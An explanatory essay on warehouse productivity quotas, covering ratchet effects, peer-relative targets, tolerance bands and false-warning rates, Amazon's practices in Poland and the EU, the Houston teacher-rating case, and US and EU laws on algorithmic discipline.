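Whether workers hold back seems to depend on their other job options. In laboratory experiments, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, found substantial ratchet effects when there was no competition in the labour market, and almost none when they introduced it, whether conditions favoured firms or workers. If that carries over to real jobs, the effect should be worse in a town with one large warehouse than in a town with ten. The field evidence needs some care because Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect*, show that tests used in earlier studies could indicate a ratchet effect where there was none.

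### What a model learns from restrained output

When people hold back, a model that treats their output as their capacity underestimates both what they can do on a good day and how much bad conditions reduce their capacity.

Suppose the hypothetical pickers keep to 90 units an hour although the average picker could make 100. If heat slows her by 8 units, she could still make 92, so she records 90 as usual. Leaving aside chance differences between shifts, her record changes only on days more than 10 units worse than normal. About 84% of days will look identical. Software trained on these records will estimate that moderate heat has no effect and that the warehouse needs no allowance for it.

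The employer may then decide that such steady workers can manage 95. They can on an ordinary day, but on the day when heat reduces capacity by 8 units, the average picker can make only 92 and misses the target. The model predicted no difference between the two days, but the employer had removed the slack that absorbed the effect of the heat.

Fear of a warning distorts the records the other way. BusinessWorld reported in December 2025 that more than 44% of employees in a union survey at Amazon Poland had given up breaks to meet a target. The union has an interest in the answer, but skipped breaks do raise the recorded rate. A picker who makes 100 units an hour while working, and takes two paid 15-minute breaks in a ten-hour shift, averages 95 units an hour. If she works through both breaks she averages 100, and a model trained on her records will overestimate by about 5% what she can do with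 the rest she is entitled to.

An employer can check whether a target is making fast people ease off or slow people strain by plotting how far each shift finished from the target. If an unusual number of shifts end just above it, the target is affecting output. Both problems produce the same cluster, so the employer would need to ask workers what is causing it.

### The case for comparing workers with each other

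There is still a good argument for comparing people with their co-workers. In *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), the economist Bengt Holmström set out what is now called the informativeness principle, that pay should depend on any signal that adds information about what a person did, beyond what her own results show. Her colleagues' output on the same day is such a signal, because they worked in the same heat.

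If the employer compares an average picker in the hypothetical warehouse with the average of 100 colleagues working at the same time, the day's effect is in both figures and cancels. The difference between them has a standard deviation of about 6.1 units instead of 11.7. She then misses a target set 10 units below the colleagues' average on 5% of shifts, whether the day is good or bad. When conditions lower everyone's output by 20 units, the colleagues average 80, the target falls to 70, and she still misses it only 5% of the time. She would miss a fixed quota of 81 on 57% of such days.

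The comparison gives the same protection as measuring every condition perfectly, as in the calculation for the adjusted quota, but it needs no thermometer or log of stoppages. It works even for conditions that nobody has thought of.

A peer-relative target allows for conditions that affect everyone only if it compares people on the same day. Amazon's British and Polish targets use the output of earlier weeks, so they make no allowance for today's heat. If conditions raise output 5 units above usual in May and lower it 10 units below usual in June, a June quota based on May is 15 units too high. These targets still rise when people meet them, as peer-relative targets do, but they lack the allowance for shared conditions that would justify the rise.

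A margin also differs from a rank, because everybody can meet a target set 10 units below the average, but someone is always in the bottom tenth, however good the group is. Lazear and Rosen (1981) analysed schemes in which rewards depend on people's rank and not on the distance between them. If ten equally able pickers work together and the one who comes last each month gets a warning, each has a 72% chance of getting at least one warning in a year through luck alone.

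### When the comparison is unfair

Comparing workers with each other corrects only for the conditions they share. If nearly everyone has a new scanner and one picker has an old one that reduces her output by 10 units, she will miss her target on about half of her shifts if it is set 10 units below the group's average. The same problem arises when workers handle different goods. In Poland the software can move a worker between a dozen or so functions in a day, each with its own quota, and some of those functions do not separate large products from small ones.

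The employer can limit her comparison group to people with the same equipment in the same zone, but such groups soon become small. With four colleagues instead of 100, luck affects their average more, and the average picker's misses rise from 5% to about 10%.

People can also improve their standing by making others look worse. The Amazon pickers who logged out to avoid a scattered route left it for somebody else. Not helping colleagues is even easier, and harder to notice. Rozmysłowicz and Krzyżaniak list helping a newly hired colleague among the activities that count as "time off task" in Poland. When a target is based on coworkers' output, a worker who helps a colleague loses time and raises the output she has to match.

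Comparing workers with one another is least useful when they all overwork. If a whole shift pushes through a hot afternoon for fear of finishing last, the average stays high and so does the target. Nobody moves up the ranking, and the records don't show that the pace was harmful.

An employer can avoid much of this by using colleagues' output only to estimate how bad conditions were that day. Suppose an engineer's standard is 90 units and the group normally averages 100. If the group averages 80 one day, the employer lowers the engineer's target by 20, to 70, but if the group averages 105, the target stays at 90. The normal average also has to stay fixed, or the ratchet returns. Workers could lower the day's target by slowing down together, but a manager who saw output drop by 20 units without heat or a stoppage would have good reason to ask why.

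### What workers told the European Parliament

In late October 2026, seven members of the European Parliament's employment committee visited two Amazon warehouses in Germany and one in Poland. Workers told them that opaque algorithms kept raising performance expectations, while management denied monitoring individual employees, according to The Brussels Times' *Amazon warehouse visit highlights need for EU workplace AI rules, says MEP* (2026). Li Andersson, who led the delegation and presented its report in November, said that "the faster you work, you are rewarded with having to work even faster."

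Walsroder Zeitung's *Arbeiten gegen den Countdown* (2026) reports that her colleague Kim van Sparrentak said a screen counted down in seconds after each scan. Van Sparrentak also said that staff at a highly automated site could play a game against each other to see who was fastest. There is no evidence that Amazon sets targets from the game, but if ordinary scan records include the hours when staff played, the players' extra speed is in the data.

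Amazon's denial is hard to reconcile with its letter in Britain, which describes targets that reflect the rate an employee "is naturally able to perform at". The company could not know that rate without measuring individuals. At a hearing in January 2026, it had also rejected the claim that it used technology to monitor workers, but did not elaborate on how it used technology for its productivity targets, according to The Brussels Times' *US tech giant Amazon finally faces EU lawmakers over warehouse conditions*. The company's prepared statement, Zapolsky's *Opening remarks to European Parliament Committee on Employment and Social Affairs*, covers pay, robots and safety but not targets.

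The workers' account is incomplete too, because neither newspaper gives figures for how quickly targets rose, and a visit of a few days could not have measured it. Amazon could answer the question by publishing each site's monthly targets alongside the dates on which it changed the equipment or the method. 24Kurier's *Europejska Komisja Zatrudnienia i Spraw Socjalnych* (2026) reports that Andersson said in Poland that workers did not know what data the company collected or how it arrived at their individual ratings. On 15 December 2026, the European Commission is due to publish a proposed Quality Jobs Act, which will cover algorithmic management.

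### Three rulings in Poznań

Polish judges have disagreed about Amazon's percentile. In 2018 and 2022 the Circuit Court in Poznań ruled against workers Amazon had dismissed for missing their quotas, and found the evaluation objective and fair.

In between, the same court ruled against Amazon, which had dismissed a packer named Maciej in 2016 and listed the weeks in which he missed his target. In some of those weeks he had reached 99.68% and 96.8% of it, according to Workers' Initiative's *Amazon loses three lawsuits in a row* (2019), the union's own account. Both shortfalls are smaller than the 5% margin that the parties to Rubin's arbitrations typically accepted. He had met the target in 10 of the 18 weeks at issue, twice reaching 120%.

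A district court reinstated him in 2019. It held that an evaluation cannot rest on constant rivalry or ignore a worker's good results. The Circuit Court upheld the ruling in 2020 and objected to the assumption that at least 10% of employees would get a negative evaluation no matter how diligently they worked.

That objection slightly overstates the arithmetic. Because the quota comes from the previous month, everyone could in principle beat it this month, but they would all then face a higher one the next month, which is hardly better.

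The disagreement may last, because the sums in dispute were too small for an appeal to Poland's Supreme Court.

### When a standard should change

Polish law has a rule against raising targets just because workers meet them. Article 83 of the Labour Code allows an employer to revise work standards when technical or organisational changes make the work more efficient. Amazon argues that the article does not apply, because its quotas do not determine piecework pay. But if Amazon sets new rates only because its processes have improved, it could follow the rule with little difficulty.

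Under such a rule, the employer has to say what changed and measure that part of the job. Suppose the packer with a standard of 41.4 seconds a box gets a better tape dispenser that saves four seconds of normal time. With her 15% allowance, the new standard is (36 − 4) × 1.15 = 36.8 seconds, and the target rises from 87 boxes an hour to 98. If she then fills 105 an hour, the extra seven come from her own effort or skill, and the target stays at 98. The employer can still lower the target on a hot day.

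When new equipment arrives, nobody knows how fast people will be after some practice, so a standard frozen early may turn out far too loose. The employer can label the first standard provisional, announce a date for a second study and freeze the standard set after that study.

Fixed review dates help for the same reason. The picker on the $10 bonus would keep the full value of her extra work until the next review. But if the employer based that review on recent output, she would have a reason to slow down shortly before it, so the review should time the job again instead of averaging the last few weeks. If an error makes the standard too tight, the employer should correct it without waiting for the review.

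An employer that insists on a percentile can at least stop recalculating it over a rolling window. If it calculated the target once from a fixed group and kept the records of people who later leave, the target in the table would stay at 89.7.

Periods without a quota provide another check. Union pressure once got Amazon to suspend its productivity measurement in Poland for a time, according to vnLab (2022), a laboratory at the film school in Łódź. During such periods, an employer should keep recording output and suspend only the consequences, because it learns nothing if it stops measuring.

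Workers will hold back if they expect the employer to use those records to set the next quota, so the employer also has to promise in advance to use them only to loosen targets. If pickers average 100 units with a quota and 94 without, they may be slacking without it or straining to meet it. Comparing injuries and skipped breaks in the two periods would help to tell which.

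## What may follow from a missed target

Even if a quota is never raised, some people will miss it through no fault of their own, so an employer also has to decide what happens when someone does. A manager can ask what happened, give a written warning or dismiss the worker, and the more a decision harms the worker, the stronger the evidence for it should be.

One missed target is weak evidence that a picker is underperforming, because even the average picker in the hypothetical warehouse misses a quota of 90 on about one shift in five. The rate is about 5% on ordinary days and 50% on days when conditions lower output by 10 units.

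Suppose the employer warns anyone who misses the target three times in 20 shifts, which is roughly a month's work. If conditions vary independently from day to day, the average picker would get a warning in about 78% of months, although she works normally in all of them. If every day were ordinary, she would get one in about 7%. Five hot days that each lower output by 10 units, in an otherwise ordinary month, raise her chance of a warning to 69%.

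### Fewer false warnings

A tolerance band is a margin around a target within which a shortfall is not counted. Arbitrators accepted differences of 5 to 10% between two competent time studies, and that range is a reasonable first guess at the band's width.

| A shift counts as a miss below | Average picker's misses | Months in which the three-miss rule catches her | Months in which it catches her if she eases off by 10 units an hour |
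|---|---|---|---|
| 90 (no band) | 20% | 78% | nearly 100% |
| 85.5 (5% band) | 11% | 36% | 99% |
| 81 (10% band) | 5% | 8% | 85% |

The 10% band removes nine in ten of the false warnings and still catches most people who reduce their effort. It is arithmetically the same as a quota of 81, but people can keep aiming for 90 while consequences start only below 81.

A second safeguard is to check whether many people missed the target on the same day, which the employer can do without knowing what went wrong. If the employer ignores every miss on a day when more than 30% of the staff fell below 90, this excludes about a third of days in a large warehouse like the one in the example. The average picker's chance of three counted misses in 20 shifts then falls from 78% to about 1%, even without a tolerance band, and the rule still catches a picker who eases off by 10 units in about 81% of months.

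Like any comparison with colleagues, this check can't help the one picker with a broken scanner.

A minimum observation period reduces the effect of ordinary luck. Suppose a picker is exactly as fast as her colleagues, and her employer compares her with their average on the same days. Luck alone will put her 4 or more units behind about 7% of the time after five shifts, but less than 0.2% of the time after 20. A longer period doesn't correct for a condition that stays the same from shift to shift, such as an old scanner or the slowest aisle, so the employer should move her to other equipment or another zone before the period ends.

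### More proof for more harm

Even if the employer has done all this and set a quota that an average picker meets on 95% of shifts, luck will still produce runs of misses.

| Misses in 20 shifts | Chance for an average picker | Out of 1,000 average pickers, each month |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 26% | 264 |
| 3 or more | 7.5% | 75 |
| 4 or more | 1.6% | 16 |
| 5 or more | 0.26% | about 3 |
| 6 or more | 0.03% | about 1 every three months |

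Two misses are enough reason to ask a picker whether her scanner works, because a false alarm takes only a few minutes. A written warning for three misses would go to 75 people a month who did nothing wrong, and over 12 separate months about 61% of average pickers would receive at least one. An employer that then dismissed people for their second or third warning would mostly be dismissing them for repeated bad luck.

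Dismissal at six misses would still dismiss about four of the 1,000 in a year. The true number would be higher, because the table treats bad days as independent and a heatwave causes several in a row. A count of misses also can't distinguish a picker who is making less effort from one who is older, injured or new. It is a sound reason to start an inquiry, but a dismissal should also rest on evidence of what the worker did.

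### Teachers rated by their pupils' scores

Employers do not publish how often their quotas wrongly mark people as poor performers. The closest estimates come from American schools, where many states began rating teachers in the 2010s by "value added", a statistical estimate of how much a teacher contributed to pupils' progress in tests.

Schochet and Chiang (2010), in *Error Rates in Measuring Teacher and School Performance Based on Student Test Score Gains*, simulated ratings of teachers in the upper years of primary school. A system that compares each teacher with the average would wrongly single out about 35% of truly average teachers with one year of data, and about 25% with three. It would miss similar shares of the teachers who did differ from the average by a meaningful amount. More than 90% of the variation in pupils' progress came from differences between pupils that the teacher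 does not control.

Those rates depend on the threshold the system uses. A stricter threshold would wrongly flag fewer average teachers but miss more weak ones. A warehouse should also be able to make fewer errors than a school, because a picker works some 240 shifts a year, while a primary teacher typically has one class. But the extra shifts reduce only the errors caused by conditions that change from one shift to the next.

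A good counterargument comes from Kane and Staiger (2014), who report that teachers in the bottom quarter on a single year's value added typically do worse than an average beginner for the rest of their careers. But a low-scoring group can be weaker on average and still include many people who had an unlucky year. The finding would therefore justify sending an experienced colleague to help everyone in the bottom quarter, but not dismissing any particular teacher.

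Houston's school district did use the scores for dismissals. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes how the system worked:

1. SAS, a software company, compared the progress of a teacher's pupils with the statewide average.
2. It divided the result by its standard error, so that a difference counted for less when the data behind it were thin.
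3. Anything between −1 and 1 meant "no detectable difference", and anything under −2 meant "well below" average.

The second and third steps create a tolerance band that widens when there is less evidence, which is good design. If the standard error had covered every source of uncertainty, only about 2% of exactly average teachers would have scored below −2 in a given year.

From 2012 the district also aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it judged school principals partly on whether the district met that goal. In each school year from 2011–12 to 2013–14, between 20% and 25% of the teachers it rated ineffective left. An expert for the teachers pointed out that there is no meaningful difference between scores of −2.01 and −1.99, yet they put a teacher in different categories.

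Teachers could not check their scores. SAS kept its method secret even from the district, the district never audited the results, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores even with far more access than any teacher had. If the district found a mistake in one teacher's data, it would not correct the score promptly, because it would have had to pay to reanalyze every teacher's data, which could have changed everyone else's scores.

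Judge Stephen Smith compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over a drug test after their urine samples could no longer be retested. In May 2017 he let the claim that the district had denied teachers due process go forward. He dismissed their other claims, including that the method was irrational, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". The district settled that October. According to Education Week (2017), it agreed to stop using "unverifiable" scores as a basis for dismissal and to pay $237,000 in legal fees.

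When a quota is set at a percentile of co-workers' output, an error in other people's records can change the quota for everyone, and no worker can find that error in her own data. The constitutional right to due process binds only public employers, so a picker at a private warehouse has to rely on labour law or a union contract.

### What to tell the worker and her manager

A worker can check a target only if she knows what went into it, and her manager needs the same information to judge a miss. A report for one hot shift could contain the following, if the employer measures temperature but no other conditions that vary from day to day.

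| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Target and consequence | 75 units an hour. A miss leads to a conversation. |
| Range | On days this hot, an average picker makes between 75 and 105 on nine shifts in ten. |
| Conditions included | Temperature at the workstation |
| Conditions left out | Conveyor stoppages, type of scanner, spread of the route, hours already worked |
| Age of the data | September 2025 to August 2026, including 24 days this hot. The shelves moved in October 2026. |
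| Past coverage | On 20 other hot days, average pickers met the target on 91% of shifts. The intended share was 95%. |
| Claiming a delay | Press "delay" on the scanner, or tell a union representative or supervisor within seven days. Somebody outside the shift's management answers within five. |

The list of omitted conditions probably matters most, since a manager who sees a target adjusted for heat may assume that the software has adjusted it for everything. The list can't be complete, because some conditions will not have occurred to anyone. But naming the known ones takes almost no effort, and a worker can see at once from the list whether she has something to claim.

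The line about the shelves shows that the building has changed since the data were collected. The coverage line shows that the target is slightly too strict when it is hot, which is a reason to lower it and to give near misses less weight until then.

The employer should tell workers the target before the shift begins. Afterwards it can tell them how many people missed it that day, so that a worker who fell short knows whether others did too.

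### Whether people use the ranges

There is little reason to expect managers to read such a range correctly. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tested a prototype with professional nurses and shift planners, who saw forecasts with prediction intervals drawn as a band. When asked which days were most uncertain, they tended to pick those where the band was highest rather than widest. A short on-screen explanation did not fix this, and participants also struggled to act on the information. Earlier studies had found that people understood such charts without help, so the results may depend on how the chart is drawn or what the task is.

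Labels can undo a warning about uncertainty, because a reader in a hurry can skip the margin of error and remember the label. When newspapers published ratings of New York City's teachers, they printed the margins of error and cautioned readers about them. But they also published categories from "low" to "high", and one newspaper labeled each teacher this way, according to the Shanker Institute's *Reign Of Error*.

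The problem extends beyond bell curves and school scores. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that it is still unclear how people should best use the ranges that conformal methods produce, and that researchers should study how decision-makers use them before refining the guarantees.

An employer therefore shouldn't depend on managers to interpret a chart. It can set the software to raise a flag only when misses exceed what luck and shared conditions would produce. The manager then sees a sentence such as "an average picker falls this short on one shift in eight", with the chart still available.

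Nobody seems to have tested whether managers give fewer undeserved warnings when they have this information. A large employer could do so fairly easily by showing some managers, chosen at random, only the shortfall and giving the others this information as well. It could then count the warnings each group gave for shifts when maintenance logs show that the conveyor had stopped.

### Claiming a delay that nobody recorded

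Some conditions will reach the employer only if a worker reports them. At Amazon, whether a manager cleared a gap from the record depended partly on whether he believed the worker, and Houston's teachers had no practical way to get a wrong score corrected. A better procedure could go like this:

1. The worker reports the delay in a few seconds, and any consequence waits until someone has answered.
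2. The software looks up colleagues' scans from the same line and the same minutes. If a conveyor stopped, their scans stop too.
3. Someone other than the manager who would issue the warning decides, by a fixed date.
4. If the claim succeeds, everybody affected gets the credit, including those who did not complain.
5. The employer also corrects the records from which it will compute the next target.

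The second step discourages false claims, because the employer can see that neighbouring workers kept scanning during an invented stoppage. It does not work for delays that affect only one person, such as a scanner that logs her out. If the employer keeps no log of those delays, it should accept the worker's account. The employer chose not to keep the record, and this rule gives it a reason to start, much as the British minimum wage rule makes employers keep evidence for their piece rates.

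The fourth step protects new or timid workers. It also gives the employer more information than individual appeals would, because 12 claims about one line in a week suggest that the line needs repair. A claim should never lead to a tighter target, which was the policy of some of the companies Rubin dealt with as an arbitrator.

### What the laws require

American federal law does not regulate work quotas, but some states do. The Teamsters (2026), a union that campaigned for these laws, count seven such states: California, Minnesota, New York, Oregon, Washington, Connecticut and now Rhode Island. *We're Not Robots* (2025), by the Polish union representative Marta Rozmysłowicz, compares the laws in the first five. California has since added SB 947, a law on automated discipline in any industry. The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers couriers, drivers and others who work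 through apps.

| Law | Time a quota must allow | What the worker learns | Limits on discipline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California quota law, in force since 2022 | Meals, rest, toilets, safety rules | Each quota and the penalty for missing it. On request, 90 days of her own speed data | None for missing a quota that is undisclosed or allows too little time |
| Washington, since July 2024 | The same, plus travel to breaks, required tasks, and fetching tools and safety equipment | The same, plus changes. On request, six months of data, including combined data for similar workers | The same |
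| Rhode Island, from January 2027 | Meals, rest, toilets, safety rules | Each quota, with changes two days ahead. On request, her own and combined data within 21 days | The same, and none under a new quota for two days |
| California SB 947, from July 2027 | Not covered | After the decision, that the employer relied mainly on software and a person checked it | Not solely on an automated system |
| EU Platform Work Directive, due in national law by 2 December 2026 | No list, but systems must not put undue pressure on workers | The main factors in automated decisions and their relative importance | Only a person may suspend or close an account. The platform must answer a request for review within two weeks |

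Washington's law comes closest to the time allowance an engineer would make. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 49.84.025* (2023) requires a quota to include time for rest breaks and toilet visits, for walking to them given the building's layout, and for any activity the employer requires to do the work. Suppose a picker can handle 200 items an hour while she is picking. In a ten-hour shift she has two 15-minute breaks, with two minutes' walk each way, and three toilet visits of six minutes. These take 56 minutes in total, so her quota can be at most about 181 items for each hour of the shift. If her job also requires her to fetch cardboard, the quota must be lower still.

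But the statute does not name heat, tiredness or breakdowns. A worker could argue that waiting beside a stopped conveyor is an activity the employer requires, though "activity" is an odd word for waiting. The law applies only to warehouses with more than 100 employees at one site or more than 1,000 across the state, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries.

Rules that require notice are easier to enforce than rules about time, because an inspector only has to ask for a document. Rozmysłowicz reports that California's Labor Commissioner found 59,017 violations at two Amazon sites between October 2023 and March 2024, all for failing to give workers written notice of their quotas. At $100 each, the penalties came to about $6 million, but they do not establish whether the quotas were too high.

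Amazon says it has no quotas and instead evaluates each person over a long period against the performance of the whole site. The wording of the laws gives this argument some support, because they refer to a specified speed or a quantified number of tasks, and a worker measured against a percentile may not know the number in advance. But if regulators accepted the argument, a company could escape a law requiring notice of quotas by making its target harder to know.

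Notice rules can also make it hard to adjust a quota quickly. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Warehouse Worker Protection Act* (2026) requires employers to announce any changed quota two days ahead. An employer who lowers a quota because the afternoon is hot cannot meet that deadline. Employers can probably comply by publishing the highest quota that will ever apply and the rule for lowering it. Minnesota avoids this problem by requiring advance notice only of increases.

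Rhode Island's most useful provision for appeals presumes retaliation if an employer acts against a worker within 90 days of her using her rights, unless the employer shows otherwise. The law's weakness is that employers have 21 days to hand over speed data and need not delay discipline until the worker has seen it.

### A human check on the same data

California's SB 947, signed on 30 September 2026, requires an employer that relies mainly on software to discipline or dismiss someone to have a person corroborate the decision. The employer must drop the software's output if the reviewer can't corroborate the decision or finds the output misleading. But the law's text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), lets the reviewer use the same data that produced the output. If a stopped conveyor held up a picker, a manager who rechecks the picker's scans will find the same low count and can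 honestly confirm it.

*SB 947* (2026), a June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes an earlier, stricter version of the bill that required an independent investigation and gave workers a copy of their last 12 months of data. The signed version gives them only a description of the data. It also covers only employees, whereas the earlier one included independent contractors, such as many app-based drivers.

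The committee's example of unfair software might fall outside the law. A company put AI cameras in its delivery vans, and drivers lost a bonus because the cameras penalised them when other cars cut them off. The signed law deals with discipline and dismissal, and an employer could argue that a lost bonus is neither.

Still, the law helps workers in disputes. Once a worker shows that the employer used such a system in a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove either that it did not rely mainly on the system or that it followed the rules. From July 2027 the law will also apply to employers like Andon Labs, whose AI agent recommended dismissing a shop worker in San Francisco. People at the lab chose to review that recommendation, but the law will require a Californian employer in the same position to do so.

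Besides a check, the European directive requires a platform to explain an automated decision, name a contact person, and correct a decision that infringed the worker's rights or pay compensation. The directive does not cover Amazon's warehouse staff, who depend mainly on national labour law and on the EU's data protection rules, which already restrict decisions made solely by automated means. The planned Quality Jobs Act may extend similar protection to ordinary employees, but the European Parliament and national governments would still have to agree on it.

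None of the five laws in the table requires an employer to report how often its past targets were too strict or which conditions they left out. The directive comes closest, because a courier who learns the main factors in a decision can tell that rain was not one of them.

### What employers object to

Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that SB 947 would burden companies of every size, cover harmless uses of software, and expose small firms to expensive lawsuits over any misstep. They accepted that automated tools can treat people unfairly, but thought the bill targeted those cases poorly and would discourage tools that could reduce bias. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025 for similar reasons, objecting that it required notices even for harmless tools and restricted the use of customer ratings.

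Legislators addressed several of these objections by dropping the advance notices, the limit on ratings, and a clause that would have let workers sue. Without that clause, enforcement falls to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The penalty is $500 per violation. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), written for employers, notes that the commissioner can also seek remedies such as reinstatement and that the law applies to employers of any size.

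The time managers spend on human review depends on how many people the software flags. In the warehouse with 1,000 average pickers, a threshold of four misses in 20 shifts sends about 16 of them to review each month through luck alone. At half an hour each, those reviews take one manager one working day. With a threshold of three misses, they take nearly five days. Slower pickers would add to both figures, but an employer that wants to comply using less of its managers' time has a reason to choose the more lenient threshold of four.

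The supporters' evidence that review is necessary is not strong either. They cite a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a firm that sells help with job applications, in which 60% of managers used AI for important decisions about workers and a fifth of those managers let it decide without human input. The firm is not an ideal source for this, and the figures do not show how many of the decisions were dismissals.

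Another common objection is that a full account of a target would expose trade secrets. The court in Houston answered that the vendor could keep its secrets and the district could stop basing dismissals on them. A picker needs the target number, the conditions behind it and her own records, not the source code, and most of what she needs is not secret.

The more serious worry is that employers will respond by dropping numerical targets while still pressuring people to work faster. Rhode Island's law expressly does not require anyone to use quotas or monitor speed, and an employer that doesn't monitor speed has no data to hand over. A manager could then discipline people for being "slow", and they would have no stated figure to dispute, as in Rubin's case of the "fair day's work". SB 947 would not help, because it applies only when software is involved.
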